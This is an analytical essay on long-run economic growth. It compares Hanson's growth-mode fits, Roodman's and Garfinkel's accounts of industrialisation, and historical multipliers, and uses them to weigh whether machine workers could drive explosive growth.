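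On this fit, industrialisation is only about half finished, and the economy is still speeding up towards doubling every 6.3 years. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list reply to an earlier draft, Finney (2000) doubted that industry could sustain such a rate. The evidence so far supports him. The fitted values imply world growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and nearly 6% now, but actual growth is about 3%, or a little under 4% if new kinds of goods are still adding as much as De Long assumed.

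### From past speed-ups to the next one

Hanson's forecast assumed that the next speed-up would resemble earlier ones. In the CES fit, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. He added a third case from the fossil record, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Output under hunting doubled about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041 and met no limits, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the following six years than it had in the previous two million.

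Hanson's forecast changed considerably between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a summary from June of that year, gave a doubling time of one month to four years, with the change coming within about fifty years. The December version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), said that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

The narrow range of one to two weeks for the next doubling time comes mainly from the CES form, which Hanson preferred, rather than from new data. With the revised data, the sum of exponentials still gives 18 days to four years, close to the range of June 1998. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, with an average error of 1.7% for the CES form and 1.8% for the sum, but their estimates of the next doubling time differ by a factor of up to 160.

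The forecast also depends on the choice of prehistoric evidence. In the March 2000 tables that Finney quotes, hunting followed an even slower phase of human growth and was only about ten times faster. Using that ratio as well would have added a forecast doubling time of about seven months. In the later version, Hanson replaced the slow phase with the growth of animal brains, and all the ratios fell between 140 and 250.

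The forecast dates are even less stable. If the industrial mode had lasted as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996 under the CES fit. Counting only the dominant term's growth moves those dates to 2067 or 2075.

Hanson tested his models, which few people in this debate have done, by refitting both to data ending in 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the twentieth century with what happened. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry forty years too late. Its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right, but the only comparison was with the model's own later estimate. Hanson also chose the form of both models knowing how the century had turned out.

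### Inferring from two transitions

Suppose that the speed-ups really are independent draws from one distribution, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In the CES fit, the doubling time halved 7.9 times with farming and 7.2 times with industry. The standard 95% interval for one further draw is

$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average number of halvings, $s$ their standard deviation, $n$ the number of past cases and $t$ a multiplier that allows for small samples. With two cases $t$ is 12.7, and the interval runs from −0.2 to 15.3 halvings. The next doubling time could then be anything from seven years, slightly slower than industry's, to 85 minutes.

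Adding animal brains as a third case cuts the multiplier to 4.3 and narrows the range to between three and a half days and seven weeks. So nearly all the precision comes from treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier economy. Hanson concedes that brain size does not translate directly into output.

It is also unclear what counts as a single transition. In the four-term fit, the change from farming to industry consists of two separate speed-ups, of about fifteenfold and about fourfold. The change to farming is just as hard to define. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* dates the beginnings of settled life, agriculture, cities and states to between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, and 10,000 years is a long time for a single jump.

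In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argues that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites stone-tipped spears far older than archaeologists had expected. He may be right, but this fits poorly with his own estimate that farming took over in a couple of thousand years. If a jump can take either 2,000 or 95,000 years, it is unclear what evidence would count against jumps.

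Roodman objects that the sum of exponentials has no mechanism. Taken literally, it implies that every later growth mode already existed two million years ago and was growing, and that the modes took different times to become visible. Extrapolating the industrial term backwards at a 15-year doubling time gives an output equal to one person's bare subsistence in about 1440, and less before that. Hanson mentions a better explanation, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or in which a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Growth would then depend on the state of the world, but his fitted curves do not include that dependence.

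### Garfinkel's case for a phase transition

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* contrasts two accounts of industrialisation that are broader than Hanson's. In the "stable dynamics" account, the forces behind growth stayed the same from the first farmers to the twentieth century, and growth sped up throughout as the economy got larger. In the "phase transition" account, a barrier fell or a new feedback began during the Industrial Revolution itself, and growth went from slow to fast within a few centuries. Garfinkel leans towards the second, though he says he holds the view loosely.

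If the first account is right, growth should already have been rising before 1600. Garfinkel tested this on the standard population figures, using

$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = aP^{b},$$

where $P$ is population and, as with Roodman's $B$, any $b$ above zero means acceleration. Starting in 10,000 BC and adding later data one point at a time, he found that $b$ was not reliably above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

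That interval rules out Kremer's simple model, in which $b$ is one, but only narrowly excludes Roodman's estimate of 0.55, which has its own margin of error. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, he did find acceleration before industrialisation, but it came mainly from the period between 10,000 and 5000 BC, when farming began, and disappeared when that period was left out. So the test's weak evidence for early acceleration shouldn't be read as evidence that there was none.

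The evidence that growth accelerated between 10,000 BC and 1500 depends heavily on the estimate of world population in the year 1, which Newberry would class as educated guesswork. In Kremer's data, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from about 0.04% a year in the first period to 0.06% in the second. If the population in the year 1 were 231 million, growth would have been equally fast in both periods. Paul Christiano, who defends smooth acceleration, accepted in his reply that an error of this size is quite possible and that little evidence about acceleration over these years remains without these data.

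Garfinkel also looked at studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in a region. Most show a large burst of growth within a few thousand years, often followed by a plateau or decline. Growth during these bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This looks more like separate jumps than one continuous acceleration. But he did no statistical analysis of these data, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that they were useless for telling the two accounts apart. People who take up farming also leave different remains, so the counts may rise faster than the population.

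His better evidence comes from outside the population series. China had about thirty times Britain's population during the Industrial Revolution, but most of the key inventions came from Britain, which is surprising if scale drove invention. Modern countries also show that barriers can matter more than scale. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for long periods, mainly because their institutions differed.

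Robert Allen's history of the Industrial Revolution gives an example of a possible barrier. As Garfinkel summarises it, growing trade raised English wages, and England also had unusually cheap coal. Inventors could therefore profit from machines that saved labour and burned fuel, whereas such machines would not have been profitable where wages were low. Once research on these machines had begun, it could sustain growth by itself and spread to other countries.

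### The replies by Roodman and Christiano

Roodman replied under Garfinkel's post that nobody can say which curve fits better without first stating how the data may depart from it. Suppose someone proposes

$$y = f(t) + e,$$

where $f$ is a curve and $e$ the error. If $e$ can be anything, every curve fits perfectly, including the Manhattan skyline. A proper model also states how large the errors are likely to be and whether one affects the next. An S-curve that flattened in 1950, for example, would leave a long run of errors in the same direction as population kept rising. That pattern is evidence against the curve, even if each error is modest.

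He is right, and the criticism also applies to Hanson, because an average error of 1.7% doesn't measure how likely the data are under the model. Garfinkel had also objected that Kremer's regression would give a positive slope after any lasting rise in growth. Roodman answered that Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns. But specifying an error process can't correct population figures that partly reflect their estimators' belief in a smooth curve.

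Christiano's main objection is that Hanson's model is less simple than Roodman's. Hanson's fits each have eight adjustable numbers, and Roodman's has four, counting the size of the random shocks. Extra adjustable numbers allow a closer fit whether or not the model is true. Even someone who finds three eras as plausible as continuous acceleration must spread that belief over many possible dates and speeds, so any particular version is less likely before seeing the data. Christiano added that people take the three eras seriously mainly because of the same historical folklore that Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures.

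Garfinkel replied that his view rests on how differently foragers, farmers and industrial societies live. He listed changes in energy, transport, education, finance and attitudes to progress that came with industry. Christiano thought this list weakened the case. He argued that seven independent changes would happen at different times and produce a gradual acceleration, so a sudden one needs a reason for them to coincide. Garfinkel answered that they did roughly coincide, and that historians such as Allen draw causal links between them. The exchange leaves the question mostly unresolved. Simplicity is a reasonable tie-breaker between models of the same process, but it is a weak reason to dismiss evidence that the process changed.

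Roodman also complained that he had seen no compact theory that produces growth in episodes. Day and Walter partly supply one in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. Their model of population, technology and social infrastructure can switch between phases or collapse, and they derive probabilities for each switch. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in bursts, and said he had started with the smooth model because it was easier to make rigorous.

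### Growth between 1500 and 1800

The period from 1500 to 1800 should distinguish the accounts, because they imply different increases in the growth rate. By De Long's figures, world output roughly tripled over those years. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, and ignoring depreciation, that should have made growth about 1.8 times as fast. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate should have tripled. Hanson's CES fit implies that it rose more than eightfold, from 0.13% to 1.1% a year.

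In De Long's estimates, the average growth rate rose about sevenfold from 1000–1500 to 1750–1850. This rise is steeper than the feedback models suggest and closer to Hanson's fit, but Hanson fitted his model to De Long's numbers. The comparison supports a jump only to the extent that De Long's income figures are reliable, and he calculated them from guesses about population.

Christiano read the same period as the best evidence for continuous acceleration, because the data are better than for earlier times and growth rises throughout. Garfinkel thought it could equally be the transition itself, since a transition need not be sudden. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both early, one between 4000 and 3000 BC. By that standard industrialisation was not abrupt,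 which supports Garfinkel's point about suddenness but does not show which account is true.

A single-barrier account makes no firm prediction about the growth rate in these centuries, but it does imply that growth before the barrier falls should be of the old kind and should fade. China fits this well. Its population seems to have more than doubled in the eighteenth century, but much of the increase came from American maize and potatoes, which farmers could plant on land too poor for rice or wheat. According to estimates that Garfinkel cites, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per head fell by about a quarter. Part of the world's acceleration therefore came from the spread of American crops, an event unlikely to recur.

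England fits less neatly, because if productivity there began to grow around 1600, a new kind of growth had started well before steam. That suggests either a long transition or several barriers falling in turn. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that every improvement eventually runs out of places to spread, so a smooth curve in total output may consist of many separate boosts close together. This makes it hard to date a break from output figures.

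Christiano did not see China as a serious problem for the stable account. He argued that a few centuries are noise on a scale of ten thousand years, and that China might well have industrialised within another five hundred years. That is consistent with Roodman's model, but it makes the stable account very hard to refute, because if a delay of five centuries counts as noise, the location and date of the Industrial Revolution are not evidence against it.

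The data show that growth rose enormously after 1750, but not whether it had already been rising for the previous five thousand years. Better curve-fitting will not settle that question, but more reliable regional population histories might, along with evidence on how much early growth came from invention rather than new land and crops.

### What each account implies for machine intelligence

If growth has accelerated continuously, the trend can be extrapolated to a date when it reaches infinity, but that date depends on the period chosen. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated hyperbolas from different periods of history. The hyperbola based on growth from the year 0 to 500 reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, the one based on 500 to 1000 does so in about 2100, and the one based on 1300 to 1950 does so in the late twentieth century. And if only machines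 can restart a trend that stalled along with population growth, the relevant date is when those machines arrive, which can't be extrapolated from medieval population figures.

If growth came in separate jumps, their past frequency gives a base rate for another, but with only two jumps the estimate is very uncertain. Two transitions in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BC would imply about a 1% chance of another between now and 2100. But Christiano argues that the chance of acceleration should depend on how much the economy grows, not on how many years pass. In Hanson's CES fit, output has doubled about 26 times since two million BC, with two transitions. At 3% growth it would double about three more times by 2100, which gives a little over a 20% chance of another transition.

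Counting doublings makes more sense if new modes come from people trying things, since people try more things in a larger economy. But two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Across a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate, the answer ranges from about 3% to almost 60%. A base rate for jumps in general also doesn't show that AI will cause the next one. Hanson no longer expects an early jump by default. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he describes his default vision as several centuries of economic decline and a pause in innovation, beginning in about forty years, as population falls.

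Hanson's account suggests that a new growth mode should be visible on a small scale, growing at its own fast rate, before it affects total output. In about 1750, the number of scientific journals was doubling every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. He tentatively connects the journals' growth rate with the later speed of industrial growth. By 2000, computer hardware had been doubling in power every one to two years for decades. But Hanson also notes that many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, and almost all of them slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them.

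In Christiano's account of how growth could jump, an automated part of the economy that doubled every year or two would add about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about ten points a year or two later. In that case, even a jump would be visible in the sector that caused it for some years beforehand.

If the Industrial Revolution removed a single barrier to growth, it is no basis for a forecast unless the present economy faces an equivalent barrier. If growth rose because coal and new crops relieved a shortage of land, the closest modern equivalent is the shortage of labour, which machine intelligence could relieve. If it rose because people came to believe in progress and governments stopped obstructing trade, richer countries have already made those changes and cannot repeat them. Growth might also slow after such a jump. *Additive Growth*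 (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages, and that the size of the yearly increase changed in the distant past. Between such changes, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that his conclusion hardly depends on whether growth accelerated continuously or in separate jumps. If better data ruled out continuous acceleration, he would turn to Hanson's growth modes, which also suggest a dramatic acceleration this century and fundamental limits not long afterwards. He admits there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern and that his case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth curve. But he adds that growth theory predicts explosive growth from full automation whatever the historical data show.

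The argument does support the weak conclusion that novelty alone is no reason to rule out another acceleration. Garfinkel agrees with this much, and thinks that if there have been two jumps, there will probably be at least one more eventually.

Karnofsky's argument is less successful as a case for an acceleration this century. He replaces one extrapolation with another, so he never tests his conclusion against the possibility that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, which would imply nothing about the next hundred years. His extrapolation is also much weaker than Roodman's. Roodman's curve makes an explosion by mid-century the expected outcome, while two past jumps are compatible with a 3% chance of an acceleration this century. The argument from growth theory does not depend on any of these models or on the Industrial Revolution, but on whether machines can replace labour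 in production and research.

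## How large a speed-up the precedent supports

Many people who expect explosive growth rely on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution had a definite size, and the second is that today's growth rate should be multiplied by it. They reason that growth rose about tenfold then and could therefore rise tenfold again, to 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu define their subject this way, as an acceleration of about an order of magnitude, "similarly to how the Industrial Revolution accelerated global growth".

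### One event, many multipliers

The table applies several versions of the multiplier to today's growth, taken as 3% a year for total output and 2% for output per head. Most of the rates come from the earlier growth table. The fourth row uses *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022), which describes even Britain's growth after 1700 as "not particularly fast".

| Quantity and periods compared | Before | After | Multiplier | Implied growth today |
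|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, 1000–1500 and 1850–1900 | 0.10% | 1.6% | about 15 | 45% |
| British output per head, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 | 0.07% | 1.02% | about 15 | 29% |
| World output per head, 1750–1850 and 1850–1900 | 0.17% | 0.95% | about 5.5 | 11% |
| British output per head, 1086–1700 and 1700–1870 | 0.13% | 0.48% | 3.7 | 7% |
| British total output, 1652–1750 and 1750–1850 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.2 | 10% |
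| British output per head, 1652–1750 and 1750–1850 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.5 | 3% |

The last two rows cover the same country in the same years, but growth in total output tripled while growth in output per head rose by only half, because the population was growing much faster than before. Output per head is the better guide to AI if the machines are tools for a fixed number of people. Total output is the better guide if they are extra workers whose number grows with output, as population once did. In that case, nearly all of the extra growth would be growth per person, since there would be few extra people to share it. The larger multipliers therefore require the stronger version of premise 3, in which machines replace workers rather than merely help them.

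The largest multipliers also come from comparing periods that are centuries apart. Periods that follow directly on one another give between 1.5 and 5.5. And there may be no multiplier at all for the longest comparisons. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that trend growth in British output per head was zero before the 1660s, and nobody can divide by zero. In percentage points, the rise between Clancy's two periods is 0.95, and adding that to today's 2% gives about 3%. (Hanson's multipliers of over a hundred compare whole growth modes, and they raise the same problem on a larger scale.)

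The rise in British growth was also slow. Output per head grew about 0.4% a year in 1652–1750 and 1.0% in 1850–1913, and the midpoints of these periods are about 180 years apart. If the growth rate rose by the same proportion each decade, it rose by about a twentieth per decade, or two thirds per century. Starting from 2%, the same pace would bring growth to 2.1% after ten years and 3.3% after a hundred. A tenfold rise within a decade or two would require a far faster transition than Britain's. AI may well make that possible, but the British case is not evidence for it.

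### Is yearly volatility the right yardstick?

Clancy doubts that growth rates will rise tenfold again, partly because single years of growth at ten times the average rate were common before industrialisation and are rare now. In his July 2026 analysis, he also measures the British acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth (roughly, the typical gap between one year's growth and the average). By that measure, an equally large acceleration would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year. Incomes would then double every 25 years, compared with every 35 years at 2%.

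The frequency of years with growth at least ten times the average is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten times a number close to zero is still close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that yearly growth before industrialisation followed a bell curve with an average of 0.07% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Growth would then have exceeded 0.7% in more than four years out of ten. With a modern average of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points, ten times the average is 20%, which is nine standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. Most of this difference comes from the very low average before industrialisation.

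Clancy's measure in standard deviations avoids this problem but has another. It amounts to

$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{now}} + (1.02\% - 0.07\%)\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{now}}}{\sigma_{\text{then}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of yearly growth in each period. Much of $\sigma_{\text{then}}$ came from harvests. A bad harvest cut output, and a normal one the next year restored it. If English weather had been calmer and had halved $\sigma_{\text{then}}$, with the same long-run growth, the formula would predict twice as large an acceleration today. Yet nothing about coal, steam or invention would have been different. Random errors in the medieval estimates work the other way, by raising $\sigma_{\text{then}}$ and so lowering the forecast.

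Crafts and Mills separate the trend from these swings. They find that output between 1270 and 1913 fluctuated around a trend whose slope changed at a few dates, so the effect of a bad year faded. If swings fade quickly, average growth over $T$ years differs from the trend by only about

$$\frac{\sigma}{T}.$$

With the illustrative 4 points, the typical error over the 63 years from 1850 to 1913 is 0.06 points, and the rise of 0.95 points is about fifteen times as large. Even if every shock had been permanent, the typical error would be $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.5 points, and the rise would still be nearly twice that. An English observer in 1750 had seen many years with 1% growth but never 60 years that averaged 1%. He had good reason to doubt that such growth could last, which weakens Clancy's argument that an acceleration today would be a much greater departure from experience.

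Averaging over longer periods doesn't by itself change the 2.8%, because it shrinks modern swings in growth in the same proportion as earlier ones. The weak point is the assumption that a lasting change in growth should be proportional to yearly swings. Neither the land explanation nor the feedback between population and ideas implies this. Industrialisation also changed the swings themselves, since economies that depended less on farming had fewer harvest shocks, and some of the improvement in long-run growth may have come from fewer or milder years of decline.

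A yardstick based on long-run stability would not be much better. Frontier growth has been so steady for 150 years that any real change would look nearly impossible by that yardstick, yet trend growth of zero had lasted nearly four centuries in Crafts and Mills's data when it ended. Clancy's calculation shows that "as large as the Industrial Revolution" can reasonably mean something far below 30%, but it is not a good estimate of how large the next acceleration would be.

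### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

The multiplier also depends on the assumption that percentage growth is the natural thing to multiply. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test this assumption on total factor productivity. They compare two models, leaving out the random noise here:

$$A_{t+1} = A_t(1+g) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t + b.$$

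In the exponential model, productivity $A$ grows by a percentage $g$, while in the additive model it grows by an amount $b$ that does not depend on the level of $A$. Both $g$ and $b$ can drift slowly over time.

The test uses American data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–1946. For each year, it estimates the trend from the data up to then and forecasts productivity ten years ahead. A model scores well if it gave a high probability to what then happened. The exponential model starts with 90% of the weight. The evidence is inconclusive up to about 1960, but by the end of the sample nearly all the weight is on the additive model. With productivity in 1890 set to one, the additive model's typical ten-year error is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model. The additive model also forecasts better in 22 of 23 countries.

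If American productivity is set to one in 1947 and rises by 0.025 every year, growth starts at 2.5%, falls to 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity has doubled, and reaches 1% after 60. This is close to the actual slowdown, and it requires no decline in the yearly gain. A multiplier for future growth therefore depends on its base year. A future rate of 5% would be twice the American rate of 1947 and about six times today's, although the yearly gain has been much the same throughout.

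According to Jones and colleagues, productivity at the frontier grew roughly linearly within each of three periods, 1650–1830, 1830–1930 and 1930 to the present, with breaks in $b$ between them. In the American data, with productivity in 1890 again set to one, the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, a multiplier of 3.5. In the exponential model, the same change is a rise in the growth rate from about 1.5% to about 2%, a multiplier of 1.3.

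If AI caused another break, percentage growth would jump and then fade. Continuing the post-war line gives productivity of about 3 in 2026 and growth of about 0.8% a year, from which one can work out the effect of a larger yearly gain:

| Yearly gain | Productivity growth at first | Years until productivity doubles | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.8% | 119 | 0.4% |
| 3.5 times as large, as around the 1930s | 2.9% | 34 | 1.5% |
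| 10 times as large | 8.4% | 12 | 4.2% |

Output per worker would grow faster than productivity, because higher productivity makes more investment worthwhile. If capital earns three tenths of income and investment keeps pace, output per worker would grow about 1.4 times as fast as productivity. With a yearly productivity gain ten times as large, it would then grow about 12% a year at first and 6% after twelve years. To keep productivity growing at 30% a year, the yearly gain would have to grow 30% a year too.

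The additive model does not rule that out. It describes growth between breaks, and neither model predicts the break in the 1930s. The yearly gain was larger after each break, so the curve as a whole still bends upwards. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the model also does not explain why the gain has stayed so constant since the 1930s while the number of researchers has risen a great deal. If machine researchers multiplied and the gain grew with them, the percentage growth rate would not have to fall. Still, the finding undermines the habit of treating a past multiplier as a permanently higher percentage rate.

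### Electricity, cars and computers

People who choose a later technology than steam as their precedent usually expect much less from AI. One argument in the Asterisk debate is that electricity, chemistry and computers each radically changed material life but barely show up on a chart of American growth, which has stayed near 2% a year for over a century. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, shows such a chart, comparing American income per head since 1870 with a line that rises 2% a year.

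Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) responded to a prediction that AI would raise American growth from 2–3% to over 20% within ten years. It pointed out that electricity, consumer goods and fast travel transformed people's lives between 1870 and about 1920, but that growth figures for those years were not extreme.

If each of these technologies counts as a precedent, the typical multiplier is about one. But a technology can contribute to growth even if the growth rate stays flat. In the additive model, growth would have kept falling without the larger yearly gains that began in the 1930s. If the yearly gain had stayed at 0.02, American productivity would now be growing by only about 0.5% a year. New technologies may have been needed just to keep growth near 2%. AI could likewise have large effects on work and daily life, while its main effect on measured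 growth is to prevent a slowdown.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of these technologies could replace labour in general. An electric motor replaced muscle, a car replaced a horse and a computer replaced clerks who did sums, but each still needed people to do the rest. Workers moved to other tasks, and labour remained an input that investment could not produce. Their theory explains the flat record reasonably well, because it ties long-run growth to population growth, which none of these inventions sped up. AI that could do nearly any job would be different because investment could then produce labour too.

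This is a good reply for AI of that kind, but it gives no reason to expect explosive growth from AI that does most office work while people still do the rest. Electricity and computers seem fair precedents for that more limited AI.

If electricity is a poor guide because it did not replace labour in general, then steam and spinning machines are poor guides too, which weakens the Industrial Revolution as a source for the multiplier. The Industrial Revolution differs in the role of land and population growth, but those similarities to growth under machine intelligence don't determine the size of the next acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu seem to accept this, since they find their argument from growth models persuasive even if it turns out to be a poor account of economic history. Their order-of-magnitude estimate therefore rests on what the models imply about machine labour, and the past tenfold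 rise mainly makes it seem less strange.

### What catch-up growth shows

China's output per head grew 8.1% a year from 1978 to 2022. At that rate it doubles about every nine years, and over those 44 years it rose roughly thirtyfold.

China is the best evidence that 2% growth is not close to a physical limit. Building power stations, factories, ports and housing takes time, as does moving hundreds of millions of people into new jobs, yet China did all this while growing at about four times the frontier rate for more than a generation. Anyone who argues that construction or reorganisation alone would hold an AI-driven economy to 3% or 4% growth has to explain why they did not hold China to that rate.

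But this was catch-up growth. Chinese firms could buy machines that already existed, copy methods that worked elsewhere and sell to customers in richer countries. Frontier economies have to invent new machines and find out whether anyone wants them. China's record shows how fast an economy can adopt known technology, but not how fast one can develop new technology. If AI made invention much faster, the richest countries could also have a backlog of useful designs to build, and growth of 8–10% would then have a large-scale precedent.

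Historical precedent does not support growth of 30% a year. No large economy has expanded at anything like that speed, and output would double more than three times as often as it did in China. This doesn't make such growth impossible, since China could not manufacture workers and had to train the ones it had, but any claim about it has to rely on what machines can do.

Productivity in catch-up economies did not accelerate for long either. Jones and colleagues find that it rose roughly in a straight line in Korea and Taiwan, even during their "miracle" years. The Chinese data are ambiguous because they show a sharp break around 1980 and some acceleration between 2000 and 2010. So the fastest growth on record looks more like a jump to a larger yearly gain, together with heavy investment, than self-reinforcing growth.

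Catch-up growth also does not happen everywhere. According to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Mali's output per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. This implies that Mali's growth per head averaged about 0.7 percentage points a year less than Britain's for more than two centuries.

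This matters for forecasts of gross world product, because explosive growth could be well under way in the leading countries before world output met the usual definition. Suppose that countries producing half of world output grew 30% a year because of AI and the rest grew 3%. Growth in world output would be about 16.5% in the first year, well short of Davidson's 30% threshold, and would approach that threshold only as the fast-growing countries came to dominate the total.

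### A study that assumes a doubling

A climate–economy study from August 2026 shows how much smaller the multiplier can be when modellers compare neighbouring periods. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. They consider one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which it resembles an industrial revolution. For the second, they estimate how much growth rose in three past revolutions:

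| Revolution | Measure | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 1760–1840 | English productivity, per decade | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Second, about 1870–1914 | World output per head, per year | 0.54% | 1.20% | 2.24 |
| Third, after 1970 | World output per head, per year | 1.20% | 2.50% | 2.08 |

In DICE without AI, output per head grows 1.8% a year in 2100. In Ye and colleagues' version, AI that resembles information technology raises this to 2.1%, and AI that resembles an industrial revolution raises it to 4.1%. They chose the model's parameters to multiply growth by about 2.3, in line with the three factors, so the 4.1% is not a finding about AI.

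The factors are not fully comparable, because the first measures English productivity and the others measure world output per head. The first factor also depends on using the version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model in which production came to need less land. The version with a fixed dependence on land would give a factor of about 5 and growth of nearly 10% in 2100. The third factor probably reflects catch-up growth in Asia as much as computers, since growth at the frontier did not double after 1970. If the second and third revolutions were treated as a single event, growth would have risen from 0.54% to 2.50%, a factor of 4.6.

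With little effort to cut emissions, the information-technology version of AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the model, and the industrial-revolution version adds 0.8°C. The climate costs offset about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and about a quarter in the second. Ye and colleagues regard the choice between the two futures as a deeper source of uncertainty than the technical details of AI's emissions. Clancy's fifteenfold rise would imply growth of about 26% a year, far above any rate they consider.

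Still, their way of comparing periods is more sensible than taking the ratio of late Victorian growth to medieval growth. A forecast about AI concerns how growth in the coming decades will differ from growth now, and the closest historical equivalent is the change from one period to the next. On that basis, the record gives some support to growth rising by a factor of 1.5 to 6, with the upper end depending on how one treats land and world incomes. Doubling is a reasonable choice within that range, but it is also a large change, since incomes growing 4.1% a year double every 17 years.

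## Machines as additional workers

No large economy has ever grown 30% a year, so the case for such growth rests on theory. Standard growth models predict it if capital can do the work of people (premise 3). For goods and services, that depends on what a machine worker would cost and which tasks people would still have to do.

### Why growth depends on labour and ideas

In the production function introduced earlier, $Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$, with labour's weight $\alpha$ at 0.65, twice as many machines for the same number of workers would raise output by only 27%. An economy that invests a fixed share of its output therefore reaches a point where its capital grows only as fast as output does. From then on, growth is

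$$g = n + \frac{g_A}{\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the growth of labour and $g_A$ the growth of productivity. In American private business since 1950, productivity grew 1.2% a year and labour received about 65% of income, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. The formula then gives growth of about 1.8% a year in output per worker.

More investment makes such an economy richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate, because labour soon becomes the scarce input and workers can't be manufactured.

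### Growth when capital does all the work

If machines can do everything, output buys more workers, as food once fed more people, but at the speed of manufacture. Let $v$ be the capital–output ratio, the value of all capital divided by a year's output. If the economy invests a share $s$ of output and a fraction $\delta$ of its capital wears out each year, both capital and output grow at

$$g = \frac{s}{v} - \delta.$$

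Jones and Tonetti's model starts with investment of 20% of output, a capital–output ratio of 2.5 and depreciation of 5%. With these figures, the formula gives growth of 8% minus 5%, or 3% a year, which is no faster than today. This match follows from the starting figures, because an economy that grows 3% a year with this investment rate and depreciation must have a capital–output ratio of 2.5.

Full automation does change how growth responds to investment and to cheaper machines:

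| Share of output invested | Ratio of 2.5 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 11% | 35% | 75% |

When machines can serve as additional workers, doubling investment raises growth permanently, because labour no longer runs short. Cheaper machines matter even more. With investment at 20% of output, growth of 30% requires a ratio of capital to annual output of about 0.57. The capital stock would then have to produce its own value in seven months, instead of the current two and a half years. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can do the work and are cheap relative to what they produce.

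### What a machine worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost. They assume a machine worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, which they take to be $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 2023 prices, the hardware costs about $15,000. In their model, the economy splits its investment between machine workers and other capital. There is no technical progress, and returns are constant, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. With labour's weight at 0.7, growth reaches 30% if the economy saves at least 20% of output, a normal rate for Western countries.

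Their calculation treats depreciation as negligible, although their hardware price assumes chips that run for three years. The last column below assumes that a third of the machine workers and 5% of other capital wear out each year, with investment again at 20% of output:

| Cost of a machine worker | Growth without depreciation | Growth with depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | below zero |
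| $15,000 | 30% | 5% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 40% |

At $15,000, wear and tear removes most of the growth, and the economy would have to invest about 36% of its output to reach 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that fast depreciation could double the required saving rate, and point out that East Asian countries have saved that much. But growth is even more sensitive to the price. According to the figure they cite, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which would bring the cost from $15,000 to $5,000 in about four years. However, the upper estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times higher, which puts the economy in the top row.

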